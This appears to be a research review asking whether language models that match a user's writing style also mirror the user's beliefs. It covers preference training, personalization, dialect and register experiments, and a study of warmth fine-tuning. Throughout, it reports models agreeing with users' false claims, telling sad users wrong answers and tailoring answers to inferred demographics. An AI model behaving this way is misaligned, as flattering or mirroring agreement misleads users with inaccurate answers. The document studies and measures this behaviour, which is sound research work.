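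Preference training could create the link if raters prefer both replies that sound like the user and replies that agree with the user, since both can come across as rapport. Among people, style matching may signal liking and agreement or reflect a wish for approval, according to *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023). If preference training does create the link, style matching and agreement should both increase during training, and raters should favour the reply that matches the user's style even when two replies take the same position.

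Another possible link is that similar wording leads to similar views. Pickering and Garrod speculate that people who speak alike come to think alike, and *Mimicry Is Presidential* draws on the related idea that people who converge on an opponent's language signal that they have internalised the opponent's thinking. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it, so it may be more likely to agree after opening with "ugh, brothers" than after opening with "That is a common misconception". If so, making a model write in the user's style should increase its agreement, and the effect should shrink if the model has to give its verdict first.

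A user's style may also reveal which group they belong to. Spelling, slang and dialect can indicate age, region and education, and a model might give the answer it associates with such people. It could do this in formal English, without matching the user's style. This explanation predicts that the user's style will change answers even when the user states no view, and that it will sometimes push the model away from the user's stated opinion, if that opinion is unusual for the group.

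The two behaviours may instead occur together but have separate causes. People tend to describe a row with a flatmate more casually than a tax problem, and a model may be both chattier and more lenient when the topic is flatmates. If so, the association should disappear among replies to the same question, and changing one behaviour should not affect the other.

### What raters reward

Researchers have studied preference training the most, but nearly all of that work concerns agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

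"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or friendlier. A regression then estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being picked. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chance of being picked, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%.

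One of the features was whether the reply matched the user's writing style, including its word choice, structure and level of detail. GPT-4's labels could be used to check whether replies that match a user's style also tend to agree with the user, but Sharma and colleagues didn't report this. Their appendix has a grid of correlations, but these are between the features' estimated effects on raters' choices, not between the features themselves.

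Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a behaviour more common. Let *g* be 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let *r* be the reply's score from a reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices. If training applies only a small amount of pressure, β, then

change in the rate of *g* ≈ β × Cov(*g*, *r*)

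The covariance is over the replies the model gave before this training. It equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap in average score between replies with and without the behaviour, where *p* is the behaviour's original rate. For example, if a model endorses a false claim in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the rest, and the endorsements score 0.5 higher on average, then with β = 1 the endorsement rate rises by about 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, to 28%.

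Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in real reward models, using questions where the user had a wrong answer in mind. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, replies that endorsed the error scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. When they generated more replies to each of these questions and kept only the highest-scoring one, endorsement rose. On the remaining questions, the same procedure reduced it.

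The formula holds for any behaviour, including style matching. Matching could become more common because raters reward it, or because they reward agreement and the agreeing replies already tended to match. In idealised training, each reply's probability is multiplied by e^(β*r*). If *r* is the sum of a style score and an agreement score, this multiplier splits into two independent factors. Both behaviours become more common, but if they were unrelated before training, they remain unrelated among replies to the same message. A link at that level requires raters to value the combination more than the sum of its parts, or a link that existed before training. Real training may also link the two, since a model could learn one general habit of pleasing the user.

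Later work found that raters' preference for agreement is weak and uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how strongly replies validated the user in three datasets. The table shows how often raters preferred the more validating reply, minus how often they preferred the less validating one.

| | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
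|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Some of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for confirming true claims. The worrying figure is the 23.4% in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the mistake in it.

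Developers also use language models to rate replies, and the instructions given to these judges can reward agreement along with rapport. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges told to reward values such as empathy and supportiveness, or their opposites. Rewarding the values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the opposites. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. Some instructions also asked for agreement outright, such as the one for social harmony, which rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The experiment shows how rewarding pleasantness can also reward agreement, but it did not measure whether the model's style changed.

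### Effects of training and model size

If raters rewarded both style matching and belief mirroring, preference training should increase both. Style matching mostly decreases instead. Function-word convergence was generally lower in the instruction-tuned models that Blevins and colleagues tested, and Kou and colleagues found that preference training reduced matching of informal English in all ten model series. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, that reduction suggests that informal replies to informal users scored slightly worse than formal ones.

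In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested whether models would agree with a user. The user introduced themselves as holding a certain view, for example on politics or philosophy, and the model then answered multiple-choice questions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the work as finding that sycophancy tended to increase with model size. Preference training did not remove it, and Shapira and colleagues say that it often becomes more pronounced at that stage.

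Pretraining or instruction tuning must also have contributed to sycophancy in Claude 2, because Sharma and colleagues found it before the model's reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, fewer replies repeated the user's mistakes or gave a wrong answer the user had suggested. Whether optimising for raters' preferences increases agreement therefore depends on the kind of agreement and on the method.

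Recent models do not follow the trend with size closely. Among the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, inappropriate agreement appeared in 0.18% to 47.88% of replies when the model had no information about the user. Adding a description of the user raised the rate by 21.4 percentage points in GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, a much more capable model. Developers now train models to avoid sycophancy, which could hide any effect of size.

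These comparisons are evidence against the idea that preference training increases both style accommodation and belief mirroring, but they don't rule out a link between the two within a model. After training, a model could match its users' style less on average and still agree with them most often in the replies where it does match.

Comparing average scores across models is also unreliable, because the result depends on which sycophancy test is used. Klem and Peters cite an earlier comparison in which SycEval, which mostly tests agreement on facts, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of several models, while ELEPHANT, which tests social behaviour such as validation, ranked it the least. If Gemini matched its users' style unusually closely, the SycEval scores would suggest that style matching goes with more sycophancy, and the ELEPHANT scores would suggest that it goes with less.

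### Agreement in longer conversations

Models do not seem to match their users' style more closely as a conversation goes on. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* found no consistent change in ChatGPT's style matching from turn to turn. But Jain and Park found that a model often agrees with a user more when it has a longer history with them.

In one study, 38 American students used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions over two weeks. Each student had one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 queries. To measure agreement, the researchers took ten Reddit posts about conflicts in which readers had blamed the poster, and rewrote them as situations that any student might describe. Five models gave advice on each situation with no history, with a student's conversation history, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student drawn from that history. A judge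 model counted advice as over-agreeing only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The judge matched the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample.

| | Over-agreed with no history | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
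| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In the first three models, the profile increased agreement far more than the full history did. A profile describes the student but contains little of the student's writing, so it gives the model hardly any style to match. The profile's larger effect is therefore hard to explain if matching style produces agreement. However, the prompt containing the profile also included an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for much of the increase.

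The effect of the conversation history may also come from something other than the user. Unrelated conversations of the same length increased agreement by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The students' histories also contained replies from GPT-4.1 Mini, which was already the most lenient of the five models. A model given dozens of supportive replies in the assistant's role may continue in the same way, which would be closer to the pretraining explanation than to mirroring the student.

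Perspective mirroring, by contrast, varied with how accurately the model guessed a student's political views. Jain and Park had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain one possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration, with and without the student's history. The students rated how similar each explanation was to their own political views, from 1 to 4, and how accurately the model had guessed those views, from −2 to +2. The history made no significant difference to similarity on its own, but for each extra point of accuracy, it raised the similarity rating by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

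Perspective mirroring therefore seems to depend on what the model can infer about the person, as the group explanation requires. But how well the model understood a student's personality had no significant effect on agreement, meaning whether it took the student's side in a conflict. The student's gender and politics had no significant effect either. With only 38 students, though, the study could have missed modest effects.

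Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment used invented users and covered more models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while a different person's profile made little difference. This also looks like tailoring to the user, but the researchers had written each message for a particular invented person, so another person's profile may have had little effect because it didn't fit the message. Previous conversation with an invented user increased agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when a different user sent the message. A long conversation about maths and science reduced it by 1.45 points, whereas Jain and Park's unrelated conversations, about factual information and writing tasks, increased agreement in three models.

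None of these studies measured style and agreement in the same replies. The conversations in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* had at most ten exchanges and used older models, so they can't show whether style matching would stay flat over 90 queries. The contrast is only a weak reason to doubt that one cause drives both behaviours.

There is also some evidence that models can mirror a user's beliefs without first matching the user's wording. In Parikh's tests, nearly every model agreed more once the user had settled on an option, even though the models could answer only "yes" or "no" and so could not match the user's style. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise reports that a stated opinion biases the model while it is still retrieving an answer. Style matching could still add to agreement in longer replies.

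Studies of similarity in meaning are less helpful here, because two texts can be close in meaning by sharing a topic. If a user writes "bats are blind" and a model replies "bats aren't blind", the reply is on the same topic but disagrees with the user. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, in *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style*, found that models' answers were closer in meaning to the question than people's were, and *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* also reports convergence in meaning.

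### Why a raw correlation would mislead

The obvious test is to score many conversations for style matching and agreement and see whether the two correlate. No published study appears to have done this, and Jain and Park list the mirroring of style and tone as future work. The closest result comes from *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, in which people's ratings of a model's uncritical agreement rose with their ratings of its empathy and agreeableness. Those ratings don't measure style matching, because a reply can seem empathic without resembling the user's writing.

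A simple correlation between style accommodation and belief mirroring would probably be positive even for a model that never adapts its style, because endorsing a claim means repeating it. The effect is clearest for negations. Suppose 100 users say "bats can't see" and 100 say "bats are blind". A model endorses half the claims in each group by repeating them, and corrects the other half with "bats can see" or "bats aren't blind". Among the endorsements, every reply to a message with a negation contains one, as do half of the replies overall, so the coordination score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Among the corrections, no reply to a message with a negation contains one, but half of the replies overall still do, so the score is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

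The model has used the same plain style with everybody, yet it seems to converge when it agrees and diverge when it disagrees. Averaging the scores over nine classes of function word doesn't remove this effect. Even if the other eight classes showed no difference, negations would create a gap of 0.11 between endorsements and corrections, larger than ChatGPT's average score in English. Real replies would show a smaller gap, partly because many corrections begin with "no".

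Nouns and names have the same problem. In one test, Sharma and colleagues showed assistants famous poems credited to the wrong poet, such as John Donne's "Song" credited to Sylvia Plath. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it repeated the wrong name without correcting it. Blevins and colleagues counted repeated proper nouns as convergence. Repeating "Plath" uncorrected would therefore raise both scores. Convergence fell after instruction tuning except on proper nouns, so this exception may have little to do with style.

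The user's message can also create a correlation between style matching and agreement. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that signalled high openness. If the less open messages also use short, emphatic sentences that are easy to match, matching and agreement will rise together without either causing the other. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which used a model to rate agreement in 10,019 conversations, notes that what a chatbot brings up depends partly on what the participant has said to it, so differences between conversations can't all be attributed to the chatbot.

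### An analysis that avoids the problem

The best comparison is between many replies to the same message, because the user's claim, tone and openness stay constant and only the reply varies. If the model almost always rejects the claim when the user states no view, nearly every endorsement in these replies counts as belief mirroring. The model should also endorse the claim in some replies but not all, so that the two groups can be compared.

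The style score must not reflect the claim itself. Researchers can add an unrelated request to the message, such as "bats are blind btw. also need a name for my pub quiz team", and score style only in the part of the reply about the quiz team. They can also write a formal version of the same message and measure how much more similar the reply is to the user's version than to the formal one, so that words shared by both versions largely cancel out. Half the claims should contain a negation, so that researchers can check whether the claim still affects the score.

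With these scores, a regression can estimate the link:

endorsement = message effect + *b* × style match + *c* × length + error

The message effect controls for everything that replies to the same message have in common. If *b* is positive, the model endorses the claim more often in replies that match the user's style more closely. If *b* is zero, the raw correlation came from the questions, the users or the repeated words.

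Running the analysis on the same model at each stage of training would help distinguish the explanations. A positive *b* after pretraining alone would support the idea that style and opinion persist together within documents. If it appeared only after preference training, raters' preference for the combination would be a more likely cause. Researchers could test whether wording leads to agreement by having the model give its verdict either before or after the rest of its reply and checking whether *b* is smaller when the verdict comes first.

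A *b* of zero would be consistent with style accommodation and belief mirroring having separate causes, but also with a model that infers the user's group from their style. All replies to one message respond to the same user style, so this inference would affect them all alike. Detecting it requires changing the user's style while keeping the claim the same.

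## Testing whether a user's style changes the model's answer

The simplest test is to write the same claim in two styles, with the same confidence, and see whether the model's answer changes. A formal user could write "I am certain that bats are blind. Is that correct?" and a casual one "im certain bats are blind. is that correct". Researchers count how many replies to each version say that bats are blind.

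If that count is higher for the casual user, style has changed the answer. But it may not have changed belief mirroring, because the model might also tell casual users that bats are blind when those users believe bats can see.

### Crossing style with the user's view

To test whether a user's style changes the model's answer, researchers need four versions of the message, with each of two views written in each of two styles. The table shows how often two invented models answer that bats are blind.

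| Invented example | User says bats are blind | User says bats can see | Effect of the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, formal user | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Model A, casual user | 45% | 5% | 40 points |
| Model B, formal user | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Model B, casual user | 45% | 30% | 15 points |

The last column is the mirroring score within each style. The effect of style on belief mirroring is the difference between the two scores:

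effect of style on mirroring = score for casual users − score for formal users

For Model A, this is 40 − 15, or 25 points, so the model mirrors casual users more. It is zero for Model B, which gives casual users the wrong answer more often whatever they believe, perhaps because it handles informal text less accurately. An experiment that used only the false claim would find the same rise in wrong answers in both models, from 20% to 45%.

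The difference combines the random error in four rates, so measuring it precisely takes many replies. With 100 independent replies per version, Model A's 25-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 800 replies per version. The messages should also cover many claims, since a model might respond differently to a claim about bats than to one about tax.

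The choice of scale also affects the result. On the logarithmic ratio that Bhalla and Gligorić use, Model B would score 0.60 with formal users and 0.18 with casual ones, so it would seem to mirror casual users less. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used the same arithmetic to study film recommendations. They put hints about the user's race and gender, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, into a conversation and then asked for five films. In Llama 3 8B, hints that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of films stereotyped by race by 26 points when other hints suggested a woman, but by only 10 points when they suggested a man. Testing race alone would have missed this difference. However, the hints were mostly about what the user did or liked,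 rather than how they wrote.

Most of the experiments below vary only the user's style. A few cross the user's view with how confidently or emotionally the user states it, but none crosses the view with formality or dialect.

### Answers that differ between groups of users

In the best-known study of this kind, *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same set of questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to answer yes or no, or suggest a salary. The correct answer never depended on who was asking.

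| Domain | Examples of differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Medical advice | Both models told older users to see a doctor less often |
| Legal information | Llama 3 gave women answers in their favour more often than men |
| Government benefits | Both models told women less often than men that they were eligible |
| Politically charged facts | Both models gave women more liberal answers than men, and Black users more conservative answers than White users |
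| Salaries | Both models suggested less for most non-White groups, by at most just over $400 |

In some domains, the answers differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. But the average shifts for gender and ethnicity were small, roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, which is at most about 2.5 percentage points. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so ordinary questions would probably show fewer differences.

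Despite the paper's title, the study did not separate how people talk from what they say. Some users may have stated their age or ethnicity, and many had been asked to discuss their values or a controversial topic. If a model gives older people more conservative answers about climate change, it may be mirroring opinions they expressed earlier in the conversation.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* came closer to isolating style by rewriting the question itself. For example, it rewrote "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" in African American English (AAE) as "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". Across questions about health, law and salaries, the rewrite changed OLMo 2 7B's average answers by 4% to 8%, raising them on two of the three tasks and lowering them on the other. The answers from GPT-5.2 and Llama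 3.1 8B changed less.

### Medical advice and diagnosis

Two medical studies reached opposite conclusions. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered the style of patients' messages and asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model what the patient should do. The rate at which models changed their advice about managing the problem at home rose by about 7 points with typos, about 10 with hesitant language and about 13 with dramatic language. After the dramatic rewrites, the models also tended to recommend less care.

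Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, tested newer models on 400 real hospital cases. Each case came in six registers: neutral, deferential, uneducated, anxious, dialectal and medically literate. The table shows the lowest and highest rates of correct diagnosis across the six registers in Chinese. The English results were similar.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
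| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3% | 94.0% |

The models adapted their wording to the patient's. When a patient described "a heavy pressure in the chest", the models tended to repeat the phrase instead of using "retrosternal crushing pain". They used standard terms for the main symptom in 40.4% of cases after the neutral version but only 10.7% after the uneducated one. Their diagnoses barely changed. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can follow a user's vocabulary without changing its answer.

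Xia's study doesn't show that the same models would resist a user's mistaken belief, because the patients didn't suggest a diagnosis. The cases were also typical examples of common conditions, which left little room for style to change the answer. Xia scored the diagnosis, whereas Gourabathina and colleagues scored advice about what to do next, which depends more on judgement. The newer models may be more robust, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

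Style may matter more when the model can ask questions. Xia cites a study by Omar and colleagues in which the patient's communication style changed a medical agent's advice. In a conversation, a patient's style can affect what the model asks next, and therefore which facts it learns.

### Questions, confidence and emotion

Experiments on agreement have mostly varied how users phrase a view, rather than their register. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?", and turned each into ten statements. Each statement was a plain assertion, a belief ("I believe that…") or a conviction ("I am convinced that…"), either for or against the claim. Some of the beliefs and convictions used "the user" instead of "I".

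GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied in 150 to 200 words. Two judge models scored each reply from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, which included flattery and validation as well as excessive agreement. The table gives each phrasing's estimated effect on a statistical scale where higher means more sycophantic.

| Phrasing | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Question | −2.93 |
| Plain statement | −0.14 |
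| Belief | 0.72 |
| Conviction | 0.82 |

Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to all other phrasings combined scored 24 percentage points higher. Phrasing alone doesn't explain this gap, because someone who asks whether al dente pasta is preferable hasn't stated a view for the model to agree with. The comparison is closer to one between a neutral question and a stated belief than to one between two styles.

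Dubois and colleagues also conclude that sycophancy rises with the user's certainty. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because "al dente pasta is preferable" sounds at least as certain as "I believe al dente pasta is preferable", yet it scored much lower. The larger effect may come from mentioning a person who holds the view. Comparing belief with conviction is a cleaner test of certainty, and that difference was small. The estimate was also somewhat higher when the view was attributed to "I" (0.88) than to "the user" (0.66).

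Telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The reduction was largest when a separate model did the rewording and the answering model received only the question, with no stated view to mirror.

Dubois and colleagues included claims for and against each position, as a crossed design requires, but averaged over the two. Bhalla and Gligorić instead compared opposing views within each phrasing, and so found that models mirrored views phrased as commands more than views phrased as questions.

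There is one hint that casual language itself increases agreement. Dubois and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Khashabi in which models gave way to mistaken rebuttals particularly often when the user phrased them casually. But casual and formal rebuttals may also differ in their confidence or the reasons they give, so a test of casual language needs to keep both the same.

The effect of emotional tone is also hard to separate from the effect of content. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested the company's models on liberal and conservative versions of the same topics, some mildly slanted and others emotionally charged. Under its standard, according to MediaPost, "the model may mirror the user's tone" but should keep its reasoning and facts neutral. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 mostly stayed neutral and showed moderate bias mainly after emotionally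 charged prompts. Such prompts probably also make stronger claims, so the bias may be a response to the claims instead of the emotion.

### Finding out why the answer changed

Rewriting a user's message in a different style may change the model's answer for three reasons, and a test needs a separate control for each. The model may match the user's style and become more agreeable as a result, it may infer who the user is, or the rewrite may alter the message's meaning.

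| Possible reason | Control | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| The model matched the user's style | Fix the style of the reply | Kearney and colleagues; *Different Demographic Cues*; Bhalla and Gligorić |
| The model inferred who the user is | Ask the model to guess, or state the user's group in standard English | *Different Demographic Cues* |
| The rewrite altered the meaning | Check that both versions give the same information | Xia; *Different Demographic Cues* |

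In both Kearney and colleagues' study and the tests with AAE rewrites, the models could answer only with "yes", "no" or a number, so the changes in their answers didn't depend on matching the user's style.

To show that matching a user's style increases agreement, researchers would need to run the crossed design with the model free to choose its reply style, then again with every reply in formal English. If Model A's 25-point difference fell to 5 points, most of it would have depended on the casual replies. Researchers should also run the design with every reply in casual English. If formal users then got more agreement too, the cause would be the casual style of the replies, whether or not it matched the user's. None of these studies ran that comparison.

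**Inferring who the user is.** *Different Demographic Cues* asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. Llama 3.1 guessed that the user was Black for 14.5% of the AAE prompts and GPT-5.2 for 9.7%. OLMo 2 never did, although its answers changed the most. This suggests that grammar and vocabulary can change an answer directly, though a model's stated guess may not reveal everything it has inferred. A prompt's reading difficulty, measured as a school grade level, also predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task.

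In other cases, the model's guess about the user did seem to affect its answer. GPT-5.2's suggested salary differed by $1,239 depending on whether it guessed the user was Black or White. The race the prompt was meant to signal made a difference of only $238, which was not statistically significant.

If African American English (AAE) changed a model's answers only by revealing the user's race, a note saying that the user is Black should change the answers to the same questions in the same way. The two sets of changes overlapped only partly. Across questions, the changes caused by AAE had an average correlation of about 0.49 with those caused by other signals of race, compared with 0.84 between the changes caused by names and those caused by explicit labels.

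Rewriting a prompt in a different style can also change its meaning. To guard against this, Xia first listed when the problem in each case began, what triggered it, the main and associated symptoms, and the symptoms the patient didn't have. Any rewrite that departed from the list had to be redone. For the AAE prompts, a native speaker checked the translations.

Gourabathina and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to write the hesitant and dramatic messages. This is more likely to change the medical meaning than adding typos with a program, because a patient who sounds unsure whether the pain is getting worse gives the doctor less information. However, Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports that changes of style or tone did not affect human clinicians' judgement in follow-up work, which suggests the messages kept their medical meaning.

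In tests of belief mirroring, a rewrite must also preserve how sure the user seems of the claim. "Bats are blind lol" makes the same claim as "Bats are blind", but some readers will take it as a joke. Researchers should therefore have readers rate how sure the writer of each version seems, and discard pairs whose ratings differ.

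## Testing whether a warmer model agrees more

Researchers can also change the model's style while keeping the user's messages the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly. The models then gave more wrong answers, especially to users who were sad or held a false belief.

The study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, is the best-known evidence that training a model's style can change its answers. However, most of the extra errors also occurred when the user stated no belief, and a warmer model doesn't necessarily match its users' style more closely.

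### How the study worked

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intent. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies as if they came from "someone's closest and most supportive friend". They instructed it to express empathy, reassure users, validate their feelings, and use contractions and the word "we", while leaving the facts unchanged.

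The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Warmth rose steeply over the first two epochs (passes through the data) and then levelled off, so they compared each model after two epochs with its original version.

The test used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), plus 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. Each question came in 18 versions. Half included a false belief, in the form "I told them I think the answer is London". In some versions, the user was sad, angry or happy, felt close to the model, or had a lot at stake. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

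The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* reports that one original model, when asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believe he escaped.

### The average and the headline

Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers on unmodified questions by an estimated 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, the error rate of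 warm models was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

The abstract, however, says that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, so the average increase is below that range. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), helps explain this because its appendix lists the gap for each model on each version of the questions. The table shows three of the 18 question versions.

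| Extra errors after warmth training | Plain question | False belief | Sadness and a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 points | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

Only about a third of the gaps in the full appendix reach 10 points, and nearly all of those come from Qwen and Mistral. GPT-4o's gaps are mostly between 2 and 8 points. The headline range therefore describes the worse cases rather than a typical warm model. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) make a stronger claim, that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate".

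### How much of the effect is belief mirroring

Some of the 11-point gap for users with false beliefs would have appeared anyway, because the warm models made more errors in general. Averaging the appendix's figures over the five models gives these error rates:

| | Original models | Warm models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 18.7% | 25.4% | 6.8 points |
| False belief | 23.5% | 32.1% | 8.6 points |
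| Sadness | 19.3% | 30.6% | 11.3 points |
| Sadness and a false belief | 24.2% | 38.9% | 14.7 points |

When users stated a false belief without any emotional context, errors rose by 4.9 points in the original models and 6.7 points in the warm ones. Warmth training therefore added less than 2 points to the effect of the belief. When users were sad, it added 3.4 points.

The regression in Ibrahim and colleagues' earlier version, which covers all the contexts, gives a similar result. Warm models' error rates were 7.6 points higher when the user stated no belief and 11.0 points higher when the user stated a false one. Only the 3.4-point difference is specific to the belief. That difference was positive on average in all five models, ranging from about 1 point in Llama 70B to 6 in Qwen, so it is probably real, though much smaller than the full 11-point increase.

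The widely reported finding that warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with false beliefs seems to reflect mostly a general loss of accuracy. In the table, warm models gave 37% more wrong answers than the originals when the user stated a false belief, and 36% more when the user stated none.

The study also never had users state the correct answer, so its results can't give a full mirroring score.

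### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with its style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further checks.

Warm models did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and on maths problems, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. These results largely rule out general damage to the larger models, but not damage to the way they write open-ended answers, which the main experiment measured. The finding on refusals may not hold for smaller models. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, used the same kind of rewriting on four small models, and two became easier to talk into harmful answers.

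Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Shorter replies contained more errors, perhaps partly because GPT-4o marked an answer correct if any part of it was right. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points, so length explains little of it.

Refusals may explain a little more of the accuracy gap. The study dropped them for all but the disinformation questions. Of about 14,000 replies to medical questions, the original Llama 70B had 633 refusals and the warm version had 50. If the original tended to decline questions it would have got wrong, dropping those replies made it look more accurate. This could account for at most about 4 points of that model's gap on medical questions. Apart from Llama 8B, the other models showed much smaller differences in refusals on those questions.

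GPT-4o also rewrote the conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the result. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points below the originals' to 3 points above, depending on the condition, and were always lower than the warm models'. Training on these conversations therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

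But warm and cold replies differ in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. The cold instructions asked for clear, efficient information, which may help a model answer questions. Cold training raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions by 7 points, so comparing warm models with cold ones would overstate the harm from warmth.

**A warm system prompt.** In the last check, the researchers used a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to the whole conversation) to tell the original models to be warm, without any training. The effects were weaker and less consistent. The earlier version of the paper reports the results for two models in detail.

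| Change in errors with the warm prompt | Plain question | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +4.1 points | +9.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.4 points | −0.5 points |

Llama became more accurate with the warm prompt, which is evidence against a general trade-off between warmth and accuracy. But in both models, a false belief reduced accuracy more with the warm prompt than without it, by 5.3 points in Qwen and 4.0 in Llama. This held in 16 of the 18 comparisons across the two models and nine contexts.

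The prompting result is better evidence of belief mirroring than the fine-tuning results, even though the overall effects were weaker. The prompt left the models themselves unchanged, so damage from training can't explain the result. But it told them to act like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", which might itself lead a model to agree.

### A control with the tone left alone

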